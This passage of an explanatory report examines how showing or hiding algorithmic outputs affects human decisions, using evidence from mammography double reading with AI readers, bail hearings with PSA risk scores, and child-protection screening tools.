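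One plausible reason for the difference is that first readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader learns very little from an all-clear, while a recall suggests there is something to find. Knowing about a recall may also help the second reader notice a real cancer, so some of the extra agreement may be correct.

The table converts the study's results into numbers per 100,000 women. The third row follows from the published rates of recall and disagreement.

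| Per 100,000 women | Second reader blinded | Not blinded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader wants a recall | 5,090 | 5,350 | −260 |
| Second reader wants a recall | 4,730 | 5,180 | −450 |
| Both want a recall | 3,120 | 3,580 | −460 |
| Readers disagree | 3,570 | 3,370 | +200 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3,960 | 4,160 | −200 |
| Cancers found | 877 | 855 | +22 |

If blinding caused these differences, a programme that introduced it would have about 200 more disagreements to arbitrate and about 200 fewer recalls per 100,000 women. As in the earlier two-reader example, when a second reader copies a recall, the case does not go to arbitration, where most disputed recalls are dismissed. Copying matters less at centres that arbitrate every proposed recall, although two votes for a recall may still influence the panel.

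The first row of the table suggests that blinding may not have caused all of these differences. First readers always give their opinion before the second reader does, yet they also recalled fewer women where second readers were blinded. If blinding had only made second readers less likely to agree with first readers' recalls, all 460 missing joint recalls would have become disagreements. Only about 200 did, and first readers never proposed the other 260.

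Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision, or that regular blinded reading may have trained them to judge better. They also suggest that centres that use blinding may have more experienced staff or serve different women. Differences between centres cannot fully explain the pattern, because it was almost the same in the six mixed centres, where the odds of recall were about 12% lower under blinding. But the first reader chose the setting there too, so the readers who preferred blinding may have been the more careful ones.

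The main argument for blinding in England is that it produced fewer false alarms. The positive predictive value of recall was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without it. The small difference in cancers found could easily be due to chance. When Cooper and colleagues included interval cancers diagnosed within three years, sensitivity was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without it. The women whose second readers were blinded had slightly more cancer to find, at about 1,080 cases per 100,000 compared with 1,050.

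Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding for centres that arbitrate disagreements. This is reasonable despite the doubts about cause, since the change requires few resources and nothing suggests that it leads readers to miss cancers. Practice in England is still mixed, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*.

### Why the Dutch results point the other way

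In the southern Netherlands, Klompenhouwer and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded reading in a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary of the results, sensitivity was 76% without blinding and 83% with it, and interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women. But blinding increased the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%, whereas in England it was associated with a lower rate.

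The extra recalls increased false alarms from 22 to 26 per 1,000 women, or about seven more for each interval cancer avoided. Benign biopsies guided by ultrasound also rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000, and those guided by X-ray from 4.7 to 5.9.

Most of the difference between the Dutch and English results comes from how each programme handled disagreements between readers, which are more common with blinding. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whose two readers disagreed, while the English centres sent disagreements to arbitrators, who decided against recall in most cases. The Dutch team tested this explanation by having a third reader settle the disagreements from the original readings afterwards. With this simulated arbitration, the recall rate was 2.2% for blinded reading and 2.3% for unblinded reading.

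Arbitration also removed much of the sensitivity gained by blinding. Sensitivity fell from 83% to 76% with blinded reading, but only from 76% to 73% with unblinded reading. Many of the additional cancers found by blinded readers must therefore have been in disputed cases that the third reader dismissed. Those decisions did not affect any woman's care, and a panel in clinical practice might have been more cautious.

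The rule does not explain everything. Copying a recall makes no difference under the Dutch rule, so the additional recalls must have been women whom an unblinded pair would have cleared. The simplest explanation is that Dutch second readers were less willing to flag a woman when they could see that a colleague had cleared her. English second readers showed no such reluctance. Contradicting a colleague's all-clear may be easier when it only leads to arbitration, but neither study tested this.

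*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), a later study from the same region, followed 99,013 mammograms, again without arbitration. The first reader recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The blinded second reader recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. About one in five of the first reader's recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in seven or eight of the additional recalls.

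The extra cancers also tended to be less aggressive. Among invasive cancers, 59% of those found only by the second reader were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Finding the extra cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would have been unnecessary.

Coolen and colleagues had no unblinded group, so their study measures the value of a second reader rather than the effect of blinding. In Duijm's earlier study, where second readers could see the first opinion, they found only 37 additional cancers in a slightly larger group of women. This is consistent with a benefit from blinding, but the earlier programme used film instead of digital images and recalled far fewer women. Coolen's readers were also only partly blinded, since both could see whether the radiographer who took the images would have recalled the woman.

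### From a colleague's opinion to a model's

The rules for combining opinions work the same way whether an opinion comes from a person or a program. If a reader copies a program's flag and so avoids arbitration, the woman loses the same safeguard as when the reader copies a colleague. However, readers may copy a program more or less readily than they copy a colleague.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists in Strasbourg each read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, with a first reader's marks already on the images. The marks came at random from either a commercial program or one of five other radiologists. The experimenters drew all the marks as the same kind of box and revealed their source to the second reader in only half the cases.

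The second readers agreed with 93% of the human first readings and 80% of the program's, partly because the program raised more false alarms. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the program as a wrong one from a colleague. Scepticism about the program may not fully explain this difference, because some of its mistakes were easy to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

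The random disclosure is better evidence that the source itself matters. Second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. However, in 13 readings, their doubts led them to dismiss a cancer that the program had marked. No second reader dismissed a cancer marked by a human first reader.

The English figures may therefore overstate how often readers would copy a program's flag and understate how much its all-clear would influence them. English second readers seemed to ignore a colleague's all-clear, whereas the NHS readers in Taib's experiment found far fewer cancers when the program had left them unmarked. Readers may assume that a program has searched the whole image, but not that a colleague working through a long list has done so. A screening programme that can hide only some of a model's output should probably hide the all-clears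 first, even though the English study found that readers copied only recalls.

### AI as one of the two readers

A program that reads separately cannot influence the radiologist's first reading, but many trials of AI in screening do not keep the readings separate. In the Swedish MASAI trial, for example, the software assessed images alongside the radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

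The ScreenTrustCAD study, at the Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, kept the readings separate. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how two radiologists and Lunit's program Insight MMG each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Neither radiologist saw the other's result or the program's. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case and could see all the results, including the program's score and marks.

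Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what would have happened with fewer readings. Two radiologists would have found 250 cancers and recalled 1,629 women. One radiologist and the program would have found 261 cancers and recalled 1,556 women. The program alone would have found 246 cancers and recalled 861 women. All three readers together found 269 cancers and recalled 1,716 women.

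The panels saw the program's results in every case, including those that only a radiologist had flagged, so the figures for two radiologists do not describe screening without AI. The program's results may have helped the panels recognise some of those 250 cancers or dismiss some of the false alarms.

The hospital adopted the program without waiting for further trials. It has paired the program with one radiologist in routine screening since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023).

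Cancer detection can also depend on which human reader the program replaces. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers did better than first readers with or without blinding, probably because more senior staff often read second. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation, gives the same reason for expecting lower detection when software replaces the second reader instead of the first.

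Replacing a reader with software tends to produce many more disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues studied this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), using old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with a Google program. Then 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases as they would in normal practice.

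At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the share of women who needed arbitration rose from 3.9% with two human readers to 9.4% with the program. The other centre arbitrated every proposed recall, and its share rose only from 11.3% to 13.8%, because many of the women the program flagged would have gone to arbitration anyway.

After arbitration, the two pathways performed almost equally. The program's pathway found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.9% of women, while two human readers found 7.6 per 1,000 and recalled 4.2%. A companion paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had estimated that replacing a reader would bring a much larger gain, raising detection from about 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000. The two papers cover different groups of women, but the difference suggests that estimates can be too optimistic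 when nobody has tested how people respond to the program's flags.

Warren's arbitrators knew their decisions would not affect any patient. The EDITH trial will provide evidence from live screening at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

### When the panel knows that the AI raised the flag

With separate reading, the program has no influence until arbitration, when the danger may be that panels trust it too little. Subtracting ScreenTrustCAD's published totals from one another shows how its panels treated flags from different sources.

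| Who flagged the woman | Sent to the panel | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the program | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 | 22 |
| Only one or both radiologists | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 | 3 |
| The program and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 | 29 |

The first two groups had similar rates of confirmed cancer, about 1.0% and 0.8%, but the panels recalled women six or seven times as often when the flag came from a radiologist. Those recalls rarely led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas more than a fifth of the recalls based on the program's flag alone did. The panels seem to have required much stronger evidence before acting on the program's flag. They also often recalled women whom the program had cleared.

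Dembrower and colleagues suggest that when only the program had flagged a woman, the panels were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew that two radiologists had found nothing suspicious. In routine use with one radiologist, only one person would have cleared her, so the effect might be weaker.

Some of the difference may have been justified. Radiologists can flag a woman because she has reported a lump, which is information that a program reading only the images does not have. A panel might then recall her whatever the mammogram showed. The women the panels dismissed had no biopsy, so some cancers in both groups may have gone undetected. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports concerns from the trial that radiologists agreed too often with the program's false alarms and too rarely with its correct flags.

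Warren and colleagues knew which women had later developed cancer, so they could examine the dismissed flags. Their data included 371 cancers that the original screening had missed and that doctors diagnosed before or at the next screening. With the program as second reader, at least one of the two readers flagged 124 of the women with these cancers, but only 31 were still on the recall list after arbitration. With two human readers, the figures were 51 and 21. Arbitration therefore removed most of the program's advantage in finding cancers early.

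The arbitrators overruled the program on 93 women with a current or future cancer, but also on 2,307 women without one, so it would be wrong to conclude that they should have accepted every flag. Researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the program had marked the wrong place. In another 24, the clearest missed opportunities, it had marked only the cancer. In 20 more, it had marked the cancer correctly but had also made misleading marks.

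The arbitrators also had information that the program lacked, because three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the program did not analyse. A spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying, so the arbitrators may have had good reason to dismiss it. But they saw the program's marks without its scores, so they could not tell high-confidence marks from marginal ones. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each mark and having the program use earlier images.

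Another option is to show arbitrators the disputed region without telling them whether a person or a program flagged it. If the low recall rate in Stockholm came from distrust of the program, hiding the source should raise the rate. But the source is useful to know when a program has known weaknesses, and the Strasbourg readers corrected more errors when they knew it.

No study here has compared arbitration with and without telling the panel whether each opinion came from the program or a person. Warren and colleagues could not hide the source, because the program's marks were on the images and the human opinions were on paper. The Strasbourg experiment hid it by drawing every mark in the same way. A screening programme could do the same for a random half of its disputed cases, then follow the women who were not recalled until their next mammogram to see whether panels missed more cancers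 with the source hidden or shown.

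## Judges with and without risk scores

At a bail hearing soon after an arrest in the United States, one judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. There is no second reading, whereas a screening programme can send a disputed mammogram to an arbitrator. In many courts, the judge receives a score that estimates how risky release would be.

Studies of real courts mostly compare decisions made with and without a risk score, or a court's decisions before and after it adopted one. No study appears to have asked working judges to record a decision before seeing the score and then let them change it. The closest evidence comes from members of the public. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three mock criminal cases with help from a fictitious AI system,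 which was right about the first two and wrong about the third. In this and a second experiment, wrong advice harmed accuracy more when people saw it before giving their own judgement. Part of that result follows from the design, because advice cannot influence a judgement that has already been given.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Dozens of American jurisdictions, including three entire states, use a risk-scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe the tool in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, an interim report on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The inputs are the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record (including any missed court dates), but not race or sex. Each input carries a whole number of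 points, and a formula converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6. One score ranks the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, and the other ranks the risk of an arrest for a new crime. A separate yes-or-no flag marks a raised risk of violent crime.

The PSA produces only risk scores. A second step, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with local policy, state law and the county's resources to produce a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore. The judge therefore sees both a prediction and a recommendation that depends partly on how much risk local officials chose to accept.

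In Dane County, two officials searched criminal-record databases, entered the inputs into a program and printed the results. They gave copies to the prosecutor, the public defender and the court commissioner, who does the judge's job at a first hearing. The lawyers usually got theirs only minutes before the session. Each defendant's hearing took three to seven minutes. This was a very prominent form of concurrent display, because the commissioner read the printout together with the charges and the police affidavit, and usually referred to it when announcing the decision. If nobody had mentioned it by the end, one of the two officials often did.

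The printout also listed the defendant's record, on which the scores were based. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard the vast majority of the cases, told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missed court dates and its inputs. He then checked whether the defendant already had a case pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. He gave little weight to the violence flag because he considered it too coarse, and he doubted that the framework's recommendations were based on evidence. Without the printout, he could therefore miss facts about the defendant's record as well as the scores.

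### The Dane County trial

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the commissioner and the lawyers received the printout only in even-numbered cases. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 hearings from the first year, counting only each defendant's first hearing.

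Judges mainly chose between a *signature bond*, where the defendant signs a promise to return, and *cash bail*, where the defendant must deposit money to get out. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) later compared these choices with the framework's recommendations. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
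|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

With the printout, the commissioner required cash more often when the framework recommended it and less often when it did not. These shifts cancelled out, so the overall share of signature bonds hardly changed. He disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases without the printout and about 24% with it, so the printout seems to have reversed roughly one disagreement in five.

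The final results, which cover all 30 months, show the same pattern. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The printouts did not significantly change new criminal activity, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The rate of new criminal activity before cases ended was about 28% among defendants in the group with printouts and 27% in the other group.

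Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Pretrial scores are generally weak predictors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six such scores that found areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

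The other explanation is that bail rarely affects defendants' behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would cause trouble on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, showing or withholding even an excellent score could have made little difference to outcomes in Dane County. The trial is therefore better evidence of how a score changes decisions than of what a strong score could achieve where decisions affect behaviour more.

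Imai and colleagues also found signs that the printout made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores. In their data, signature bonds rose from 79% to 84% among women and fell from 74% to 72% among men. With only 400 women in the data, the margin of error on the five-point rise is about eight points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, the score widened an existing gap between the sexes even though it ignores sex.

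### Whether the score made decisions more accurate

A commissioner setting bail can mistakenly give a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or require cash from someone who would have come back without posting it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, because nobody knows what a defendant who had to post cash would have done with a signature bond. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

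Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups even though nobody knows how many people would return to court on a signature bond. Both groups should contain the same share of such people. If the commissioner gave signature bonds to fewer of them in one group, he must have required cash from more of them.

In the first-year counts, defendants who received a signature bond and came to court made up 51.6% of the group without printouts and 51.1% of the group with them. Those who received a signature bond and missed court made up 23.1% and 23.3%, respectively. The printout therefore made hardly any difference to either kind of mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement when they judged the decisions by new crimes or violent crimes.

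Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA's recommendations. This is harder to answer because in some cases the PSA recommended a signature bond but the commissioner required cash, so the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. They therefore calculated the best and worst results that the unknown outcomes would allow. The PSA alone made significantly more mistakes than the commissioner on missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by recommending cash for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model in the commissioner's place also did worse than he did.

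Some of the PSA's poor result may come from its threshold for recommending cash bail. The framework recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the commissioner working without it required cash in 25%. A more lenient threshold on the same scores might have produced fewer mistakes.

Hanson thought the PSA had improved his decisions and called it "the best tool I have". Three weeks before the trial ended, he told the researchers he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on outcomes. Judges' own reports are therefore poor evidence of how much a score helps them.

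### Carry-over into the cases without a score

Hanson saw the PSA in about half of his cases for two and a half years. He told the researchers that as he became familiar with it, he got better at partly guessing the scores in the other half, though he could not be sure of his guesses. Withholding the scores from a commissioner who has learned to partly predict them therefore hides less than withholding them from one who has never seen the PSA.

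This kind of learning makes the score look less influential than it is. Suppose a commissioner who has never seen a PSA would agree with its recommendations in 65% of cases, and one who sees it every time would agree in 76%. If experience with the printouts raises agreement to 70% in the cases where the commissioner doesn't get one, the trial will show an effect of 6 percentage points instead of 11.

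Judges who want to be consistent may also ignore a score that they see in only some cases, as Raji and Liu (2025) suggest in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. In one of their models, the judge follows the score only once the share of cases with a score passes a threshold. If that threshold is 60%, the score will have no effect in a trial that shows it in half of cases, even though showing it in every case would change every decision on which the judge and the score disagree.

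In their other models, judges respond less to predictions after seeing too many high-risk ones or too many wrong ones. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate how such design choices could alter an experiment's result. The simulations show that the problem could be serious, but they don't measure how large it was in Hanson's courtroom.

A better design would assign judges as well as cases. Some judges would never see the score, some would always see it, and others would see it in varying shares of their cases. Dane County could not do this because one commissioner heard nearly every case. Comparing his decisions with those from before the PSA would not have worked well either, because the county had also shortened the wait for a first hearing, changed its rules on drug testing and introduced text-message reminders of court dates. An easier check would be whether decisions in the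 odd-numbered cases moved closer to the PSA's recommendations as the trial went on, though the other reforms could have affected those decisions too.

The county stopped withholding the PSA before anyone knew the final results. It planned to print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The county kept the PSA after the results came in, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes it as a tool that commissioners may use but need not follow.

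### The same score for a rich and a poor defendant

A score can also change how a judge weighs other facts. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges to read a written case about a defendant convicted of a drug offence and choose between probation, jail and prison. Each judge saw one of four versions, in which the defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent and information from a risk assessment was either provided or left out (study description quoted in Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice*).

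The risk information made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. Anchoring on the score cannot explain these opposite effects, because the information was the same for both defendants. Skeem and colleagues suggest that it changed the question the judges were asking. Judges may see poverty as a reason for leniency when they ask how much someone is to blame, but as a warning sign when they ask whether that person will offend again.

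The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and each judge decided only one invented case. The researchers had also tentatively expected no such interaction, so repeating the study is more important. If the explanation is right, hiding the score will not be enough in a court that still tells judges to focus on future risk.

In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) compared people booked into jail just before and just after a large Texas county introduced a risk score for bail decisions. More of the later group were released without paying, and fewer stayed in jail. Poor defendants seemed to account for most of the change, perhaps because they are the ones who stay in jail when a court requires payment. The effects did not last beyond two months.

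### How often judges override scores, and how well

Most courts with a pretrial score leave judges free to ignore it, and judges often do. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) cites Data Collaborative for Justice figures showing that New York City's assessment recommended release without bail for 88% of defendants between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that recommendation in 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent ones. In the violent cases, they followed it for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants.

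Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. Their evidence comes mainly from American courts. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a score for prison inmates, only 3.2% of the time. Those officials must confirm or change the score's assessment without first recording their own, and they are not judges hearing two lawyers argue. Either difference might explain why they agree so often, or the score may be persuasive in most cases.

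Frequent overrides are good if judges have useful information that the score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this with bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% it rated safest. This way, a judge does not look worse than the algorithm just for being more lenient. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, they used the fact that similar defendants were assigned almost at random to stricter and more lenient judges.

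On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10%, who beat the algorithm, had similar years of experience to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which someone else on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

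In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioner did better than the PSA. The two results may not conflict, because the studies examined different algorithms and only Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. Hanson may also have been one of the better judges. Neither result shows what hiding the score would do in the mid-Atlantic city. Judges there predicted badly even with the score and might do even worse without it, but the study had no blinded group to test this.

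In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) also find that overrides may bring little benefit. In their data, 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of recommendations to release, while 22% followed more than 70%. The judges who followed them most often released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least often, with no difference in reoffending. However, a judge who would release most people anyway will also appear to follow a tool that recommends release. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the stricter judges could release more people safely, but weak evidence that the score would persuade them to.

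### Whose decision it should be

The case for withholding scores from judges rests on the idea that defendants are entitled to a decision by the judge who heard them. A score describes how people with similar records behaved in the past. If seeing it changes the judge's decision, the people who built the score and chose its cut-offs have partly made that decision, and the defendant cannot question them at the hearing.

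Judges may also follow a recommendation they don't believe. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a system that gave bail judges recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can expect less blame if the system recommended release. This is an argument for hiding the recommendation even from judges who see the score.

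A judge who did not see the score would still be influenced by other people's recommendations. In Dane County, the commissioner ordinarily ordered a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Withholding the score may therefore make judges rely more on the prosecutor, who represents one side of the case.

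Withholding scores can also deprive defendants of evidence in their favour. In New York, where the assessment recommends release for 88% of people, hiding it would mostly withhold recommendations for release. A partial solution is to print the criminal record and court history without the scores. The judge would still learn about the pending case that the prosecutor had missed, but would decide how much it matters. The Dane County trial did not test this option, so it cannot separate the effect of the facts in the printout from that of the scores.

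Another objection is that judges are inconsistent without risk scores. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. A single magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. In Dane County's first-year data, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied less when the printout was available. Greater consistency is a benefit because a defendant's freedom should not depend on which magistrate is working that day, but a weak score can also lead judges to make the same mistakes consistently.

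Manchanda and colleagues also found decisions that no simple rule could explain. These made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. Every such decision in the sample they examined involved an error in the records, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the data lacked. A score built on the same data would not reflect these things, so there is good reason to keep a judge in charge whether or not the score is visible.

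Legislatures can restrict judges much more directly than a risk score does. In 2025, after a fatal stabbing, North Carolina passed "Iryna's Law". Shang reports that it eliminates release on recognizance (a promise to return to court) and widens the range of charges for which the law presumes against release. A judge bound by that presumption has less room to act on a low score or on an independent view of the defendant.

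In *State v. Loomis*, the leading American case on risk scores in sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a risk score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and the report containing the score must include written warnings about the score's limits. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and at sentencing the judge referred to his high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial score. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret, the score relied on data about groups, and it took his sex into account. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

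The *Loomis* ruling is hard to enforce because nobody can see whether a score changed the sentence. The judge in that case said the sentence would have been the same without the score, and may have been right, but there was no record of what the judge thought before seeing it. Independent reasons for the sentence don't prove that the score had no effect, because a judge can write them after it has already influenced the decision. A provisional sentence recorded before the judge saw the score would be much better evidence.

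## Child protection scores shown at one stage and hidden at the next

American child protection agencies divide their decisions into stages handled by different people, so an agency can show a score to some staff and hide it from the rest. A bail judge, by contrast, makes the whole decision at one hearing.

### From the hotline to foster care

Most reports of suspected child abuse or neglect come from teachers, doctors, police officers and others who are legally required to report it. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. A screener or team of screeners then decides whether to *screen in* the report, which means sending an investigator to the family, or to *screen it out*. The investigator visits the home, talks to the child and the adults, and may close the case, arrange services or seek the child's removal to foster care.

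Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a large Colorado county where teams screen in about 30% of reports for investigation. About 3% of the investigated children enter foster care within 90 days. Out of 1,000 reported children, about 300 would be investigated and about 9 would enter foster care. If a team screens in a family needlessly, the visit may be distressing, but the investigator can still clear the family. If the team screens out a child in danger, there may be no further check until someone else calls.

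### Who sees the score in Allegheny County

Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It uses records of the family's past to rank, from 1 to 20, the risk that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. According to an April 2024 summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners and their supervisors see the score, but investigators and caseworkers never do.

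The county gives screeners the score because they make more than 80 decisions a day and cannot read all the available records. Before screeners had the score, they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The county hides the score from investigators so that it cannot influence their findings about maltreatment, or later decisions about whether to open a case or take a child into care.

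Even screeners do not always see a number. If the score is 18 or more and the home has a child under 16, the tool shows "high-risk protocol" and defaults to screening in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and defaults to screening out. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. This display gives a verdict without the number, the version that shifted people's answers more in the face-recognition experiment described earlier.

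Hiding the score from investigators also keeps the retraining data cleaner, because a high score cannot lead an investigator to seek the removal it predicts.

### What investigators can still work out

Investigators can't see the score, but they know it helped to select their cases, so they can infer something about it from the referral itself. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a rough idea of how much. Allegheny's screeners screened in about 45% of reports before and after they had the score, but the rate for reports with a removal score of 18 or more rose from 58% to 71%.

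Suppose 20% of reports have such a score. Among the reports that reach an investigator, the share would then be about 32%, compared with 26% before the tool. A referral is therefore a weak clue to the score, and about half of the rise from 20% to 32% comes from the screeners' own ability to spot high-risk families. The clue is stronger when the allegation is minor, because an investigator may reasonably guess that something other than the phone call led to the referral.

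The county's claim that the score does not affect removals is true only of direct effects. The county's summary cites an estimate by Rittenhouse and colleagues that the tool narrowed the gap in removal rates between investigated Black and white children from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points. If that estimate is right, the tool narrowed the gap without any investigator seeing a score, probably by changing which families investigators visited.

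In the Colorado county, investigators could have found the score in the screening team's notes or seen it while serving on that team. Grimon and Mills heard of no investigators who consulted it and found no marked change in how investigators behaved. They did not compare investigators who saw the score with those who did not, so the effect of hiding it at this stage remains unmeasured.

### The Colorado trial

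Grimon and Mills tested the score at the screening stage. A family's first report in the trial determined whether screeners could see the score, and children kept that assignment if someone reported them again. The trial therefore compared showing the score throughout with withholding it entirely. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning. They heard the allegation read aloud, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. If the family was in the group without scores, the screen showed none. Otherwise it showed a score for each child and displayed the highest most prominently. The model used only past records, so the scores did not take the new allegation into account. Teams did not have to consult the scores, but they recorded one in their notes in 73% of the cases where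 one was available, and some may have looked without writing it down.

The main results come from hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. The table shows visits per 100 children, with 95% margins calculated from the published standard errors.

| Type of hospital visit | Score withheld | Change when available | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 21 | −6 | −11 to −1 |
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 66 | −10 | −21 to +1 |
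| Avoidable emergency visit | 17 | −2 | −6 to +2 |
| Assault or self-harm | 2.0 | −0.7 | −1.6 to +0.2 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 to +0.7 |
| All visits | 190 | −2 | −50 to +47 |

Injury visits were 29% lower where teams could see the score. This is a large effect for a score that teams could ignore, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The other four measures that Grimon and Mills linked to maltreatment were also lower, though each of those differences could be due to chance.

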